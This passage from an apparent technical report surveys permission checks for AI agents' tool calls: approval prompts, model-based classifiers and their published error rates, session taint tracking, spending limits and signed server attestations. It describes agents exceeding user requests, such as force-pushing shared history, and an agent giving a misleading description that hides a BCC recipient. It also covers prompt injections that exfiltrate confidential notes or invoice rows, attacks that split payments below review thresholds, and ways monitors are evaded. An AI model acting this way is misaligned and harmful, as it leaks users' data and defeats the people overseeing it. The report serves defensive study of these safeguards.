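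Yan counted the actions people stopped, with less encouraging results. In an online simulation, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participants. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

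| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, case by case, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

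Part of the high approval rate may be a selection effect. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so less cautious people answered those prompts. Selection cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Assignment was not fully random, since Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with standing rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable.

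ConLeash might do better because it offers a rule alongside a real call and limits the rule to particular files or recipients. Yan's participants had to set one broad rule per category in advance, after judging only two examples of each. But they reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so ConLeash's favorable ratings are poor evidence that it stops more harmful calls.

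## Classifying calls with a language model

Users approve many of the risky calls that rules flag for their review, so some clients have a second language model judge the calls instead. This model, the classifier, runs after the agent's model has written a tool call and before the client forwards it. It can compare the call with the user's ordinary-language request, which labels and fixed rules cannot do. If the user asked to delete "old draft" and the agent calls `delete_note` with another title, the classifier can recognise that the user didn't request that deletion.

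### Inputs, verdicts and failures

The research guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is a simple example. For each proposed call, it receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments, the tool's schema and notes on the tool's effects. It returns "allow" or "block", and a block ends the run. Errors, timeouts and unreadable outputs also count as blocks.

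A guard that can only allow or block calls has no separate verdict for a call the user may or may not have wanted. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) therefore uses three verdicts: execute, ask and refuse. A client might ask the user before deleting a note whose title nearly matches the request, but refuse to send a password to a stranger. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the judge can return "uncertain", which triggers a second analysis of whether the user's intent or an injected instruction caused the call. This helps only when the model's verdict is uncertain, and the classifier in Yan's test of permission policies made most of its errors with high confidence.

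### Three coding agents with classifiers

Claude Code's auto mode handles a call roughly as follows, according to Anthropic:

1. The user's fixed rules apply first. They can block the call, force an approval prompt or let the call run. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Built-in tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without review.
3. Other calls, including those to outside tools, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and has instructions to err toward blocking.
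4. If the filter flags the call, the classifier examines the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and may clear it.
5. If the call is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the client turns to the user.

The classifier's policy is a list of rules written in prose. Anthropic divides them into hard denials, which nothing overrides, and soft denials, which listed exceptions or a specific request from the user can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the call.

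Of the 41 open-source clients Yao and colleagues examined, only Qwen Code uses a classifier by default, and it has a similar sequence. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* reports that the fast check takes about 300 milliseconds and the slower review three to five seconds. Qwen Code blocks calls if the classifier is unavailable, and after two such failures or three policy blocks in a row, it asks the user about the next call.

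It treats MCP much more strictly. Unless a tool's author has opted in to sharing arguments, the classifier receives only the tool's name, which keeps passwords and long documents out of its input. It therefore cannot distinguish a deletion the user requested from one an attacker planted, and it blocks most such calls. The user can add a rule that always allows the tool, but then every call to `delete_note` bypasses the classifier, whichever note it would delete.

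Codex has an optional reviewer, Auto-review, which handles approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI says an MCP call reaches Auto-review only if the tool's annotations or the configured approval mode require approval. Under the default settings described earlier, a `get_report` tool that leaks data but is falsely labeled read-only would therefore run without review.

### Published error rates

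A classifier makes a false approval when it lets a harmful call run, and a false alarm when it stops a harmless one. Both error rates are needed to judge performance, because a classifier that blocks every call makes no false approvals but also stops every harmless call.

Anthropic published rates for auto mode when it introduced the feature in March 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for OpenAI's reviewer, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode.

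| Classifier | Test set | False approvals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | not measured | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | not measured |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | not measured |
| Claude Code, tested by Ji and colleagues | 160 actions under ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
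| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | not measured | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceeded the request | 9.7% | not measured |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | not measured |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that exceeds what the user authorised while trying to complete the task. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history.

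Ji and colleagues' requests had a clear purpose but left the target, extent or risk of the action vague. The 70.3% therefore shows how the classifier performs on difficult cases, not how often it fails in ordinary use. Another 93 actions in the test never reached the classifier because a fixed rule let through edits inside the project folder, so a better model would not have caught them. Including them, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions.

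The 0.7% false-approval rate for injections in Codex covers only running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. The rate rose to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with human review. Paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also doesn't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped in those sessions. Still, the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

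Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the safeguards to prevent. The software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a better measure of what a reviewer adds. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reduction for a research guard, which cut the average success of attacks by 77.3% on two benchmarks while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points.

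### Ten harmful calls in 10,000

The two rates apply to groups of very different sizes, because nearly all calls are harmless. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. With a false-approval rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%:

- harmful calls that run: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 a day
- harmful calls stopped: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 a day
- harmless calls stopped: 9,990 × 0.004 = 40 a day

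About one alarm in six is real, even though the false-alarm rate is under half a percent. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, there would still be 40 false alarms, but about one alarm in 50 would be real.

The table compares this with other arrangements. The fast filter's rates (6.6% and 8.5%) come from Anthropic. The last row is based on the assumption that users catch as many harmful calls as the paid testers did.

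| Arrangement | Harmful calls that run | Harmless calls stopped or queried |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 1.7 | 40 |
| Prompt before every call | 8.6 | 9,990 |

The second stage lets one more harmful call through each day and removes about 800 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on the damage a harmful call would do.

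The result also depends on what the client does with flagged calls. If it asks the user about all 48, and the user again catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones, 8.9 harmful calls still run. This is slightly worse than prompting before every call, because the classifier has already missed some. Users would probably read 48 prompts more carefully than 10,000, but in Yan's simulation, people who saw only the calls a model had passed on to them still approved nearly half of the unrequested ones. Claude Code avoids much of this problem by blocking flagged calls first, so after most false alarms the agent tries again without the user having to decide.

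The figure of ten harmful calls is invented, but OpenAI's data give some idea of the scale. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied seven. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful requests, about eight of the 720 were harmful. This estimate excludes any harmful actions inside the sandbox, which were not reviewed.

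### Whose text the classifier reads

A classifier that reads the server's tool definitions and results can be misled by the server it is supposed to judge, just as the agent can. Removing that text leaves the classifier with less information about the call.

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves out the results so that planted instructions don't reach the classifier, and the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own call. In the notes experiment, such a classifier would see only the request to delete "old draft" and a call that deletes something else, which is enough reason to block the call.

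Without results and explanations, the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that identifier in a list or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding results and explanations made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the request. Leaving out the user's messages as well produced the fewest false approvals, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

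The separation is also incomplete, because an injected instruction can shape the arguments through the agent, and the server still chooses the tool's name. Claude Code's classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions. Anthropic ignores auto-mode settings stored in the project folder because a downloaded project could include settings that grant it permissions, but `CLAUDE.md` is usually in the same folder.

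OpenAI made the opposite choice and lets its reviewer read relevant tool results and make read-only checks of its own. The reviewer could therefore find out where "abc123" came from, but it could also read an instruction planted in the same result. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say how often tool results were the cause. The lower attack rates for Claude Code don't show which design is better, because the underlying models differed greatly even without a reviewer.

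*Trust No Tool* (2026) relies on server output even more. Its agent first tests an unfamiliar tool, and a model then judges from the responses whether the final call is dangerous. This can expose a tool that behaves suspiciously from the start, but a malicious server could respond normally to the trial calls and misbehave later. Trial calls to a remote server also disclose whatever data they contain.

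A client can avoid part of the dilemma by collecting facts itself. Claude Code now gives the classifier the current state of the project's files before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic made changes like this after the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the false-approval rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Collecting facts this way works only for systems the client can inspect, and it usually can't inspect a remote notes server.

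### When the call looks the same either way

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much worse a classifier performs when it cannot observe what a call does. They built 102 coding tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their system, Caper, runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace without network access, reports the effects to a classifier, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

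| What the classifier receives | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the classifier more of the conversation made it more cautious, but no better at telling dangerous tools from safe ones. Predicting the tools' effects prevented more harm but still blocked most of the dangerous tools' harmless counterparts. Only observing the effects distinguished the two groups. In the same tasks, 62.7% of dangerous runs under Claude Code's auto mode ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the figure may not match Anthropic's product.

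Like fixed rules, a classifier cannot detect the hidden side effects of a remote `get_report` tool. Caper's remedy doesn't work for remote servers, because the client cannot run them in a copy or undo what they do.

### Models against fixed rules

The main argument for using a model is that fixed rules cannot express many of the limits people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce the security instructions that developers had written in `CLAUDE.md` files. An automated count found that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, but only 35% of its matches were correct when checked against human labels, which suggests a true share nearer 6%. A permission rule can block a path or a command, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect the content.

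Users also tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They report that Auto-review stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode, which gives users less reason to write such rules.

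Fixed rules are easier to predict and audit than a model's decisions, which Li and colleagues say are opaque and can vary. All 16 of their participants trusted fixed boundaries more, though that doesn't show the boundaries are safer. OpenAI's researchers also do not expect a model-based system to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

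Claude Code and Qwen Code apply fixed denials before the classifier runs. A company that never wants an agent to call `delete_note` can block it with a fixed denial, and no persuasive request or misreading by the model will change the result. A prose rule is less certain to hold, even if an administrator wrote it. Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override an organization's soft denial, and recommends a fixed rule for actions that must never run.

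## Risk that arises across several calls

A fixed rule against `delete_note` works because a single call does all the damage. Other harm builds up over several calls, each of which a client could reasonably allow:

- Harmless calls can combine. The agent reads private notes, then opens a web page, and the page's owner receives the notes.
- An agent can split a large action into small ones. Ten payments of $50 each stay below a limit that would have stopped one payment of $500.
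- A risky request can arrive among routine ones. A user who has just approved fifty saved notes may approve a deletion without reading the prompt.

Every label can be correct in all three cases, because a label describes one tool and not the calls that came before. A prompt that shows only the pending call doesn't reveal the combined risk either, even if it appears before every call.

### The lethal trifecta

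*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text an attacker can get in front of the model), and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to read the private data and send it out. If any of the three capabilities is missing, this kind of theft fails, though a planted instruction could still make the agent delete something.

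The capabilities usually come from different tools. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations describes a demonstration that combined a calendar server, an event with a malicious description, and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attack did not require a false label on the calendar tool. Users routinely connect several servers to one conversation, so the post calls the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". A client cannot judge whether a tool that searches email is safe without knowing which other tools the agent has.

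One server can also provide all three. Willison cites GitHub's official server, which could read public issues written by strangers, read private repositories, and publish pull requests that anyone could see.

Outward communication is the easiest part of the trifecta to overlook. Any tool that fetches a web address can send data out by including it in the address, even though "read-only" is a correct label for the tool. Two correctly labeled read-only tools, one that reads private notes and one that fetches web pages, can therefore supply all three parts.

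Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. But an assistant that reads a user's email and writes replies has all three capabilities by design. A less drastic approach is to let the agent have all three and prompt the user when the agent combines them.

### Tracking a session

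Only the client can assess risk that arises across several calls, because each server receives only its own calls. SEP-1913, the draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, would help by having servers label each result as well as each tool. A summary by SamMorrowDrums lists flags for sensitive data, private data, open-world content and malicious activity, along with a record of where the data came from. In a mixed result, such as a page of search hits, each item can have its own flags.

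The client then combines the labels over the session. Let s be the session's sensitivity level, F its set of flags and A its list of sources. When a result arrives with level r, flags f and sources a, the client updates them as follows:

s ← max(s, r)  F ← F ∪ f  A ← A ∪ a

The sensitivity level can only rise, a flag stays true once it has been true, and the sources accumulate. These rules suit the way a model works, because a confidential note remains in the model's input even after ten harmless results, so the agent can still leak it.

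Suppose a user asks an agent to report on their notes about a supplier and look up the current prices on the supplier's website. The notes include confidential contract terms. The client is connected to the notes server and to another server whose `fetch_page` tool opens any web address. The client prompts the user before a call that can send data out if the session already contains both highly sensitive data and untrusted content.

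| Call | Correct label | Sensitivity of the result | Session's sensitivity afterwards | Untrusted content afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `list_notes` | Read-only, closed-world | Low | Low | No | Runs |
| 2. `get_report` on the supplier | Read-only, closed-world | High | High | No | Runs |
| 3. `fetch_page` for the price list | Read-only, open-world | Low | High | Yes | Runs |
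| 4. `fetch_page` for an unfamiliar address that contains the contract terms | Read-only, open-world | None yet | High | Yes | Asks |

The price page contained a planted instruction, which the model followed in call 4. All four labels are true, so the default rules of Codex CLI and VS Code would let every call run. The session policy stops call 4, but it would not have done so if sensitivity could fall, because the harmless price list would have reset the level to low.

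The policy also works only if the notes contain no text from outsiders. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction came from `list_notes` itself. A client that treats every tool result as untrusted would catch that case, but it would also prompt before call 3, which the user had asked for. The rule in the Model Context Protocol post that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data would do the same.

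The tracking fails if a server supplies a false flag. If the notes server marks the contract terms as low-sensitivity, or the other server marks the price page as trustworthy, call 4 runs. The rule that levels never fall prevents one server from erasing another's warning, but it doesn't help if no server gives a warning.

A client can reduce this dependence by setting the flags itself. Because the user connected the notes server to a private store, the client can treat everything from that server as private, whatever the server declares. The server can then add flags but not remove the client's. Mozilla's source code for Firefox includes flags of this sort, one for private data and one for untrusted input, and no later tool call can clear them.

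Firefox gives all the calls in a turn the same check before it applies any new flags. An outgoing call could therefore run alongside one that reads private data, but it cannot contain what that call reads, because the model wrote both calls before either returned.

Some combinations of results do harm without an attacker, and these rules miss them. In an example from *MCP-38*, an agent has a calendar entry for "Dr. Chen", location data that places the user in a medical building, and a public record that lists Dr. Chen as an oncologist. Together, these suggest that the user probably has cancer. If each result is rated low sensitivity, the maximum is also low, so the rules don't flag the combination. The catalog recommends asking for consent before an agent combines data from different sources, which requires the client to use the list of sources as well as the sensitivity level.

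### Large actions in small pieces

Many clients and policies require approval only for large actions, so an agent under an attacker's control can avoid review by keeping each action below the threshold. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this in *Approve What, Exactly?*, as one of 28 scripted scenarios run against nine approval designs. The agent tried to send $500 to a known payee in ten payments of $50, an amount the policy allowed without approval.

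The attack succeeded every time under every design when there was no limit on the total, and never succeeded when there was one. The result without a limit requires no assumption about how people behave, because the system never prompted anyone. The result with a limit depends partly on a simulated approver refusing when the limit triggers a prompt.

The limit is part of the researchers' own gateway, a program on a separate machine that checks calls before they run. By default, the gateway allows five actions or $200 in ten minutes, not counting actions that only read. Beyond that, it requires a new approval even if the user has already agreed to similar calls. An agent can still spend up to $200 every ten minutes without prompting the user, so a client that handles money would need a daily or monthly limit too.

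Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user authorize a budget in advance, but the software enforces a cumulative budget only if the developer who integrates it stores earlier payments and adds them up. A developer can easily leave this step out, and then two payments that each fit the budget both go through, even if their total exceeds it. Kodathala and colleagues found the protocol's checks otherwise sound.

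A server can't reliably track an agent's total spending for the client. A malicious server could report a false figure, and an honest one doesn't know what the agent has paid through other servers. The client can add up the payments in all the calls it forwards if it can recognize which argument is an amount.

The same reasoning applies to actions that don't involve money. `delete_note` has the same destructive label whether the agent calls it once or 200 times, and a client that remembers an approval for the tool may let all 200 calls run. A limit on the number of deletions would interrupt them. It would also interrupt a user who wants to delete 200 old notes, but answering one prompt that gives the number and lists the titles is much less work than answering 200 separate prompts.

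### Risky requests among routine ones

Users who see approval prompts too often learn to approve them. *MCP-38* lists consent fatigue as a separate threat because a malicious server can cause it deliberately. In its example of gradual escalation, a note-taking server requests approval to save a note 50 times a day for a week. By the third week it requests access to email drafts, and in the second month it requests permission to delete all notes. Each new request goes only a little further than the user is used to, and the user has already clicked "approve" hundreds of times.

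The scenario is invented, but most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to reject a clearly dangerous command even without this preparation.

The catalog's remedies include grouping similar low-risk requests into one prompt, replacing some prompts with periodic summaries, and pausing approvals when a user answers too quickly. Grouping is useful only after the client has judged the requests separately. In another of the catalog's scenarios, a server sends 100 requests in a minute, including a harmful one, and the user clicks "approve all".

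Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar flood, with up to 30 harmful requests in one session and no human participants. The table separates results that depend on a simulated user from those that come from real software or real language models.

| What they tested | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flood without rate limits | Simulated user | The attack succeeded in 100% of runs |
| Flood with rate limits | Simulated user | The attack succeeded in 45% to 60% of runs |
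| Seven kits for building agents | Nobody; a test of the software | None limited the number of waiting requests |
| 23 harmful requests, described by the agent | 15 language models | The models refused 30% |
| The same requests, displayed from the actual call | 15 language models | The models refused 98% |

The rate limits allow one waiting request per session and six calls a minute, and they lock the agent out after three refusals. Each setting had only 20 runs, so even for the simulated user the success rate under the default limits could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

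A short calculation explains most of the difference. If a user wrongly approves each harmful request with probability p, and the choices are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The researchers assume that their simulated user misses some small changes, such as a different name in an email address, 20% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 30 requests has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes three has a 49% chance. The measured 45% to 60% therefore mostly reflects the assumed miss rate. If users refused only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, an attacker with three chances would succeed more than 99% of the time. Rate limits are easy to add and worth having, but they work only if users are fairly attentive.

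The researchers also simulated fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes users more likely to approve the next. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions if the client never prompted the user, 35% if it prompted for every action, and 31% if it prompted only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under this last policy came from actions that the client allowed without a prompt. The ranking changed when the researchers assumed that users tire faster or more slowly, so the figures don't establish which policy is best for real people.

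Remembered approvals reduce the number of prompts but make each answer more consequential. In another simulated test, the agent tried to use an earlier approval for status emails to email a new recipient. Offering an "allow similar" option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the main details, because the saved approval covered only the original recipient. When the approver sometimes agreed without reading, the option raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless answer could now cover several calls.

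A risky request is harder to spot when the agent writes the description. In one of the tests with language models, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. The agent's description mentioned only the boss, just as an honest request's would. All 15 models approved the request, but all 15 refused it when the gateway instead displayed the recipients and other arguments from the call.

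The clearer display also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. In most of those refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Excluding those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. The reviewers were models, so the results don't measure how many people would notice the extra recipient.

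Elicitation has this weakness too, because the server writes the question. In a test with the protocol's Python library, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went ahead after the user's side accepted. A user who had approved many small payments through such a server could not spot a large one.

### Showing what the pending call completes

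An approval prompt can show every argument of a call and still omit information the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles invoices and may send the outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to put raw invoice rows in a file called `report.csv` and request approval to email it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

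Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, works as follows:

1. A recorder that the agent cannot alter logs every call with its arguments and effects.
2. When the agent writes a file, the ledger links the file to the data it came from.
3. Before a consequential call, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. Its verdict is "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".
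4. An automatic gate can block the call on either of the last two verdicts. Alternatively, a prompt can show the user what the call would complete.

If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes a new file z′ from files z₁ to zₖ, the ledger applies the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source of the old ones, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. As with SEP-1913, the record can only grow. But each file has its own record, so an email with an unrelated attachment needn't trigger an alarm just because the agent read invoices in the same session. This advantage shrinks if the model writes a file from what it has read, because a conservative ledger then has to count everything in the model's input as a source.

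The prompt shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the logged events that support this statement. The action is not labeled a violation, so the user still has to compare the action's effect with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested the gate in a sandbox with two small open models. Each model had 120 runs with an attack and 120 without. The gate reduced the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also reduced completed harmless tasks from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

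The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones it needed. The table covers 80 test cases in which only earlier events revealed the violation.

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 of 80 |
| No accumulated record of the session | 16 of 80 |
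| Complete, but with some events missing from the log | 51 of 80 |

Without the accumulated record, the monitor missed four out of five violations. This is direct evidence that judging calls one at a time is not enough to catch harm that arises across several calls. But the cases were scripted variants of 16 basic attacks, and an attack designed to adapt to the monitor reduced detection to 60 of 80.

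In a separate user study, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them harmful. Twenty volunteers used each of the four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
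| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the restriction and the history. Organizing the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence display reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

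The consequence display didn't help participants catch violations that depended on several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the display or the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a file whose contents have passed through several other files.

Real users would also see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, so they would have less reason to stay alert. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions a day would take 55 minutes. This kind of prompt is practical only if the client has already cleared most calls by other means.

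### The cost of judging sequences

A client therefore has to classify sequences of calls as well as individual calls. It needs a record of the kinds of data in the session, running totals of consequential actions, and a way to trace an outgoing file or message to its sources. Each of these adds overhead that a check on a single call avoids.

The client has to decide how long to keep its flags. Never clearing them is safest within a conversation, but after a morning's work most sessions will contain both private data and text from strangers, and every outgoing call will then trigger a prompt. According to *Taint tracking*, grith's documentation for a product that follows sensitive data through an agent's commands, the product's marks expire after an hour. This limits the prompts, but the data may still be in the model's input when the mark expires. The product also keeps separate records for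 each conversation, so an alarm in one doesn't affect another. However, if the agent writes a file in one conversation and sends it in the next, the product could lose track of where the file's data came from.

False alarms led grith to narrow its rules. A software build can start a compiler a thousand times, and these commands used to count against an agent that had read sensitive data. The current rules look for a connection, such as a command that refers to the sensitive file, or a program that can send data out and has been given a destination.

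The Cumulative Consent Ledger raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless test cases. At that rate, if one consequential call in 1,000 were harmful, every 1,000 such calls would produce about 42 false alerts and fewer than one real one. Remote servers often leave gaps in the log, which make matters worse. When some events were missing and the gate blocked every "unknown" verdict, only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed.

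Finally, the record is private data. It shows what the user read, whom they wrote to and where files were sent, and anyone who obtains it can draw the kind of inference that revealed the cancer patient. Storing only flags and totals exposes less than storing full events, but then the user can't check why the client raised an alarm. SEP-1913 would also let clients attach trust information to their requests. An untrusted server could learn from this information that the session contains sensitive data, and perhaps where that data came from.

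## Having someone other than the server vouch for or enforce the label

A client cannot see what a remote server does with a call, but a reviewer may have read the server's code, and a database administrator can deny the server permission to delete anything. With help from such people, a client may be able to act on a "read-only" label without relying on the server's own claim.

### Identity, truth and enforcement

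Someone other than the server can establish who wrote a label, whether it is true, or what the tool could do if the label were false. Evidence about one of these often can't be used to establish the others.

| Question | Example of evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who wrote the label? | The notes company's signature | Whether the tool only reads |
| Truth: does the tool behave as labeled? | A reviewer's reading of the code | Whether the next version will too |
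| Enforcement: what could the tool do if the label were false? | A database account that cannot write | Whether the tool leaks what it reads |

A digital signature shows who signed a tool's label and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the label is true. The signer computes the signature from a document and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that document. Suppose the operator of the notes server signs the entry for `get_report`, including `readOnlyHint: true`, while the tool's code sends a copy of every report to a stranger. The signature is valid, but the reports still leak. The signature is useful mainly afterwards, as evidence that the operator signed the false label, and clients can then stop accepting the operator's key.

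The official Model Context Protocol registry also verifies identity. According to its documentation, a server's name, such as `io.github.username/server`, ties it to a verified GitHub account or web domain. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and other services. A user can therefore learn which account published the notes server, but not whether `get_report` only reads data.

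### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a client that checks a signed statement, or attestation, before it uses a server. The attestation gives the highest sensitivity level of data that the server may handle.

The client's operator, who may be a single user or a company, first lists the signing keys to accept and the levels that each key's owner may vouch for. In the strict version, the client locks this list at startup, so a misled model cannot add an attacker's key. The server's operator publishes the attestation at a fixed address on the server's own site. Before using the server, the client then does the following:

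1. It fetches the attestation and checks that it describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. It looks up the signing key in its own list and refuses if the key is missing or has expired.
3. It checks that the list allows this key to vouch for the stated level.
4. It verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the document.
5. It compares the server's level with the level the operator requires.
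6. If the attestation names particular web hosts, it checks that the server is on one of them.

The default scale starts with public (0), internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3). A server at level s meets a required level r if

rank(s) ≥ rank(r)

A notes server with confidential clearance would therefore pass if the operator required "internal" but fail if the operator required "restricted". The operator sets the required level for each server in advance. The check does not inspect the data in a particular call, so if the model put a restricted note in an argument, the note would still go to the server.

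The signer can be the server's own publisher, as in Metere's example document. The client then accepts the level only because its operator chose to trust that publisher's key for that level. The attestation covers the server as a whole and contains no tool labels, so the client could admit the server that has the leaking `get_report` tool.

A separate list limits which tools the model may call on each admitted server. If `delete_note` is not on the list, the client refuses the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server offers the tool. Metere leaves other safeguards to handle misbehavior by permitted tools and changes after admission.

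Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the software, and tested it himself. In his hand-written tests, the client refused 31 tool names that resembled permitted ones and 12 flawed attestations, and it accepted the valid ones. A small language model then produced another 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged attestations, all of which the client rejected. These extra cases add little evidence, because the client requires an exact match for names and the model had no signing key. They do check for programming errors, and the hand-written tests found one in how an earlier version tied an attestation to its host. No test involved a correctly signed server with a falsely described tool.

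Google's Gmail server, which publishes no attestation, prompted the work. The client can skip the attestation check for such a server and rely on a configuration that Enclawed has signed and on the list of permitted tools. Most of the protection then comes from the list, which someone on the client's side wrote.

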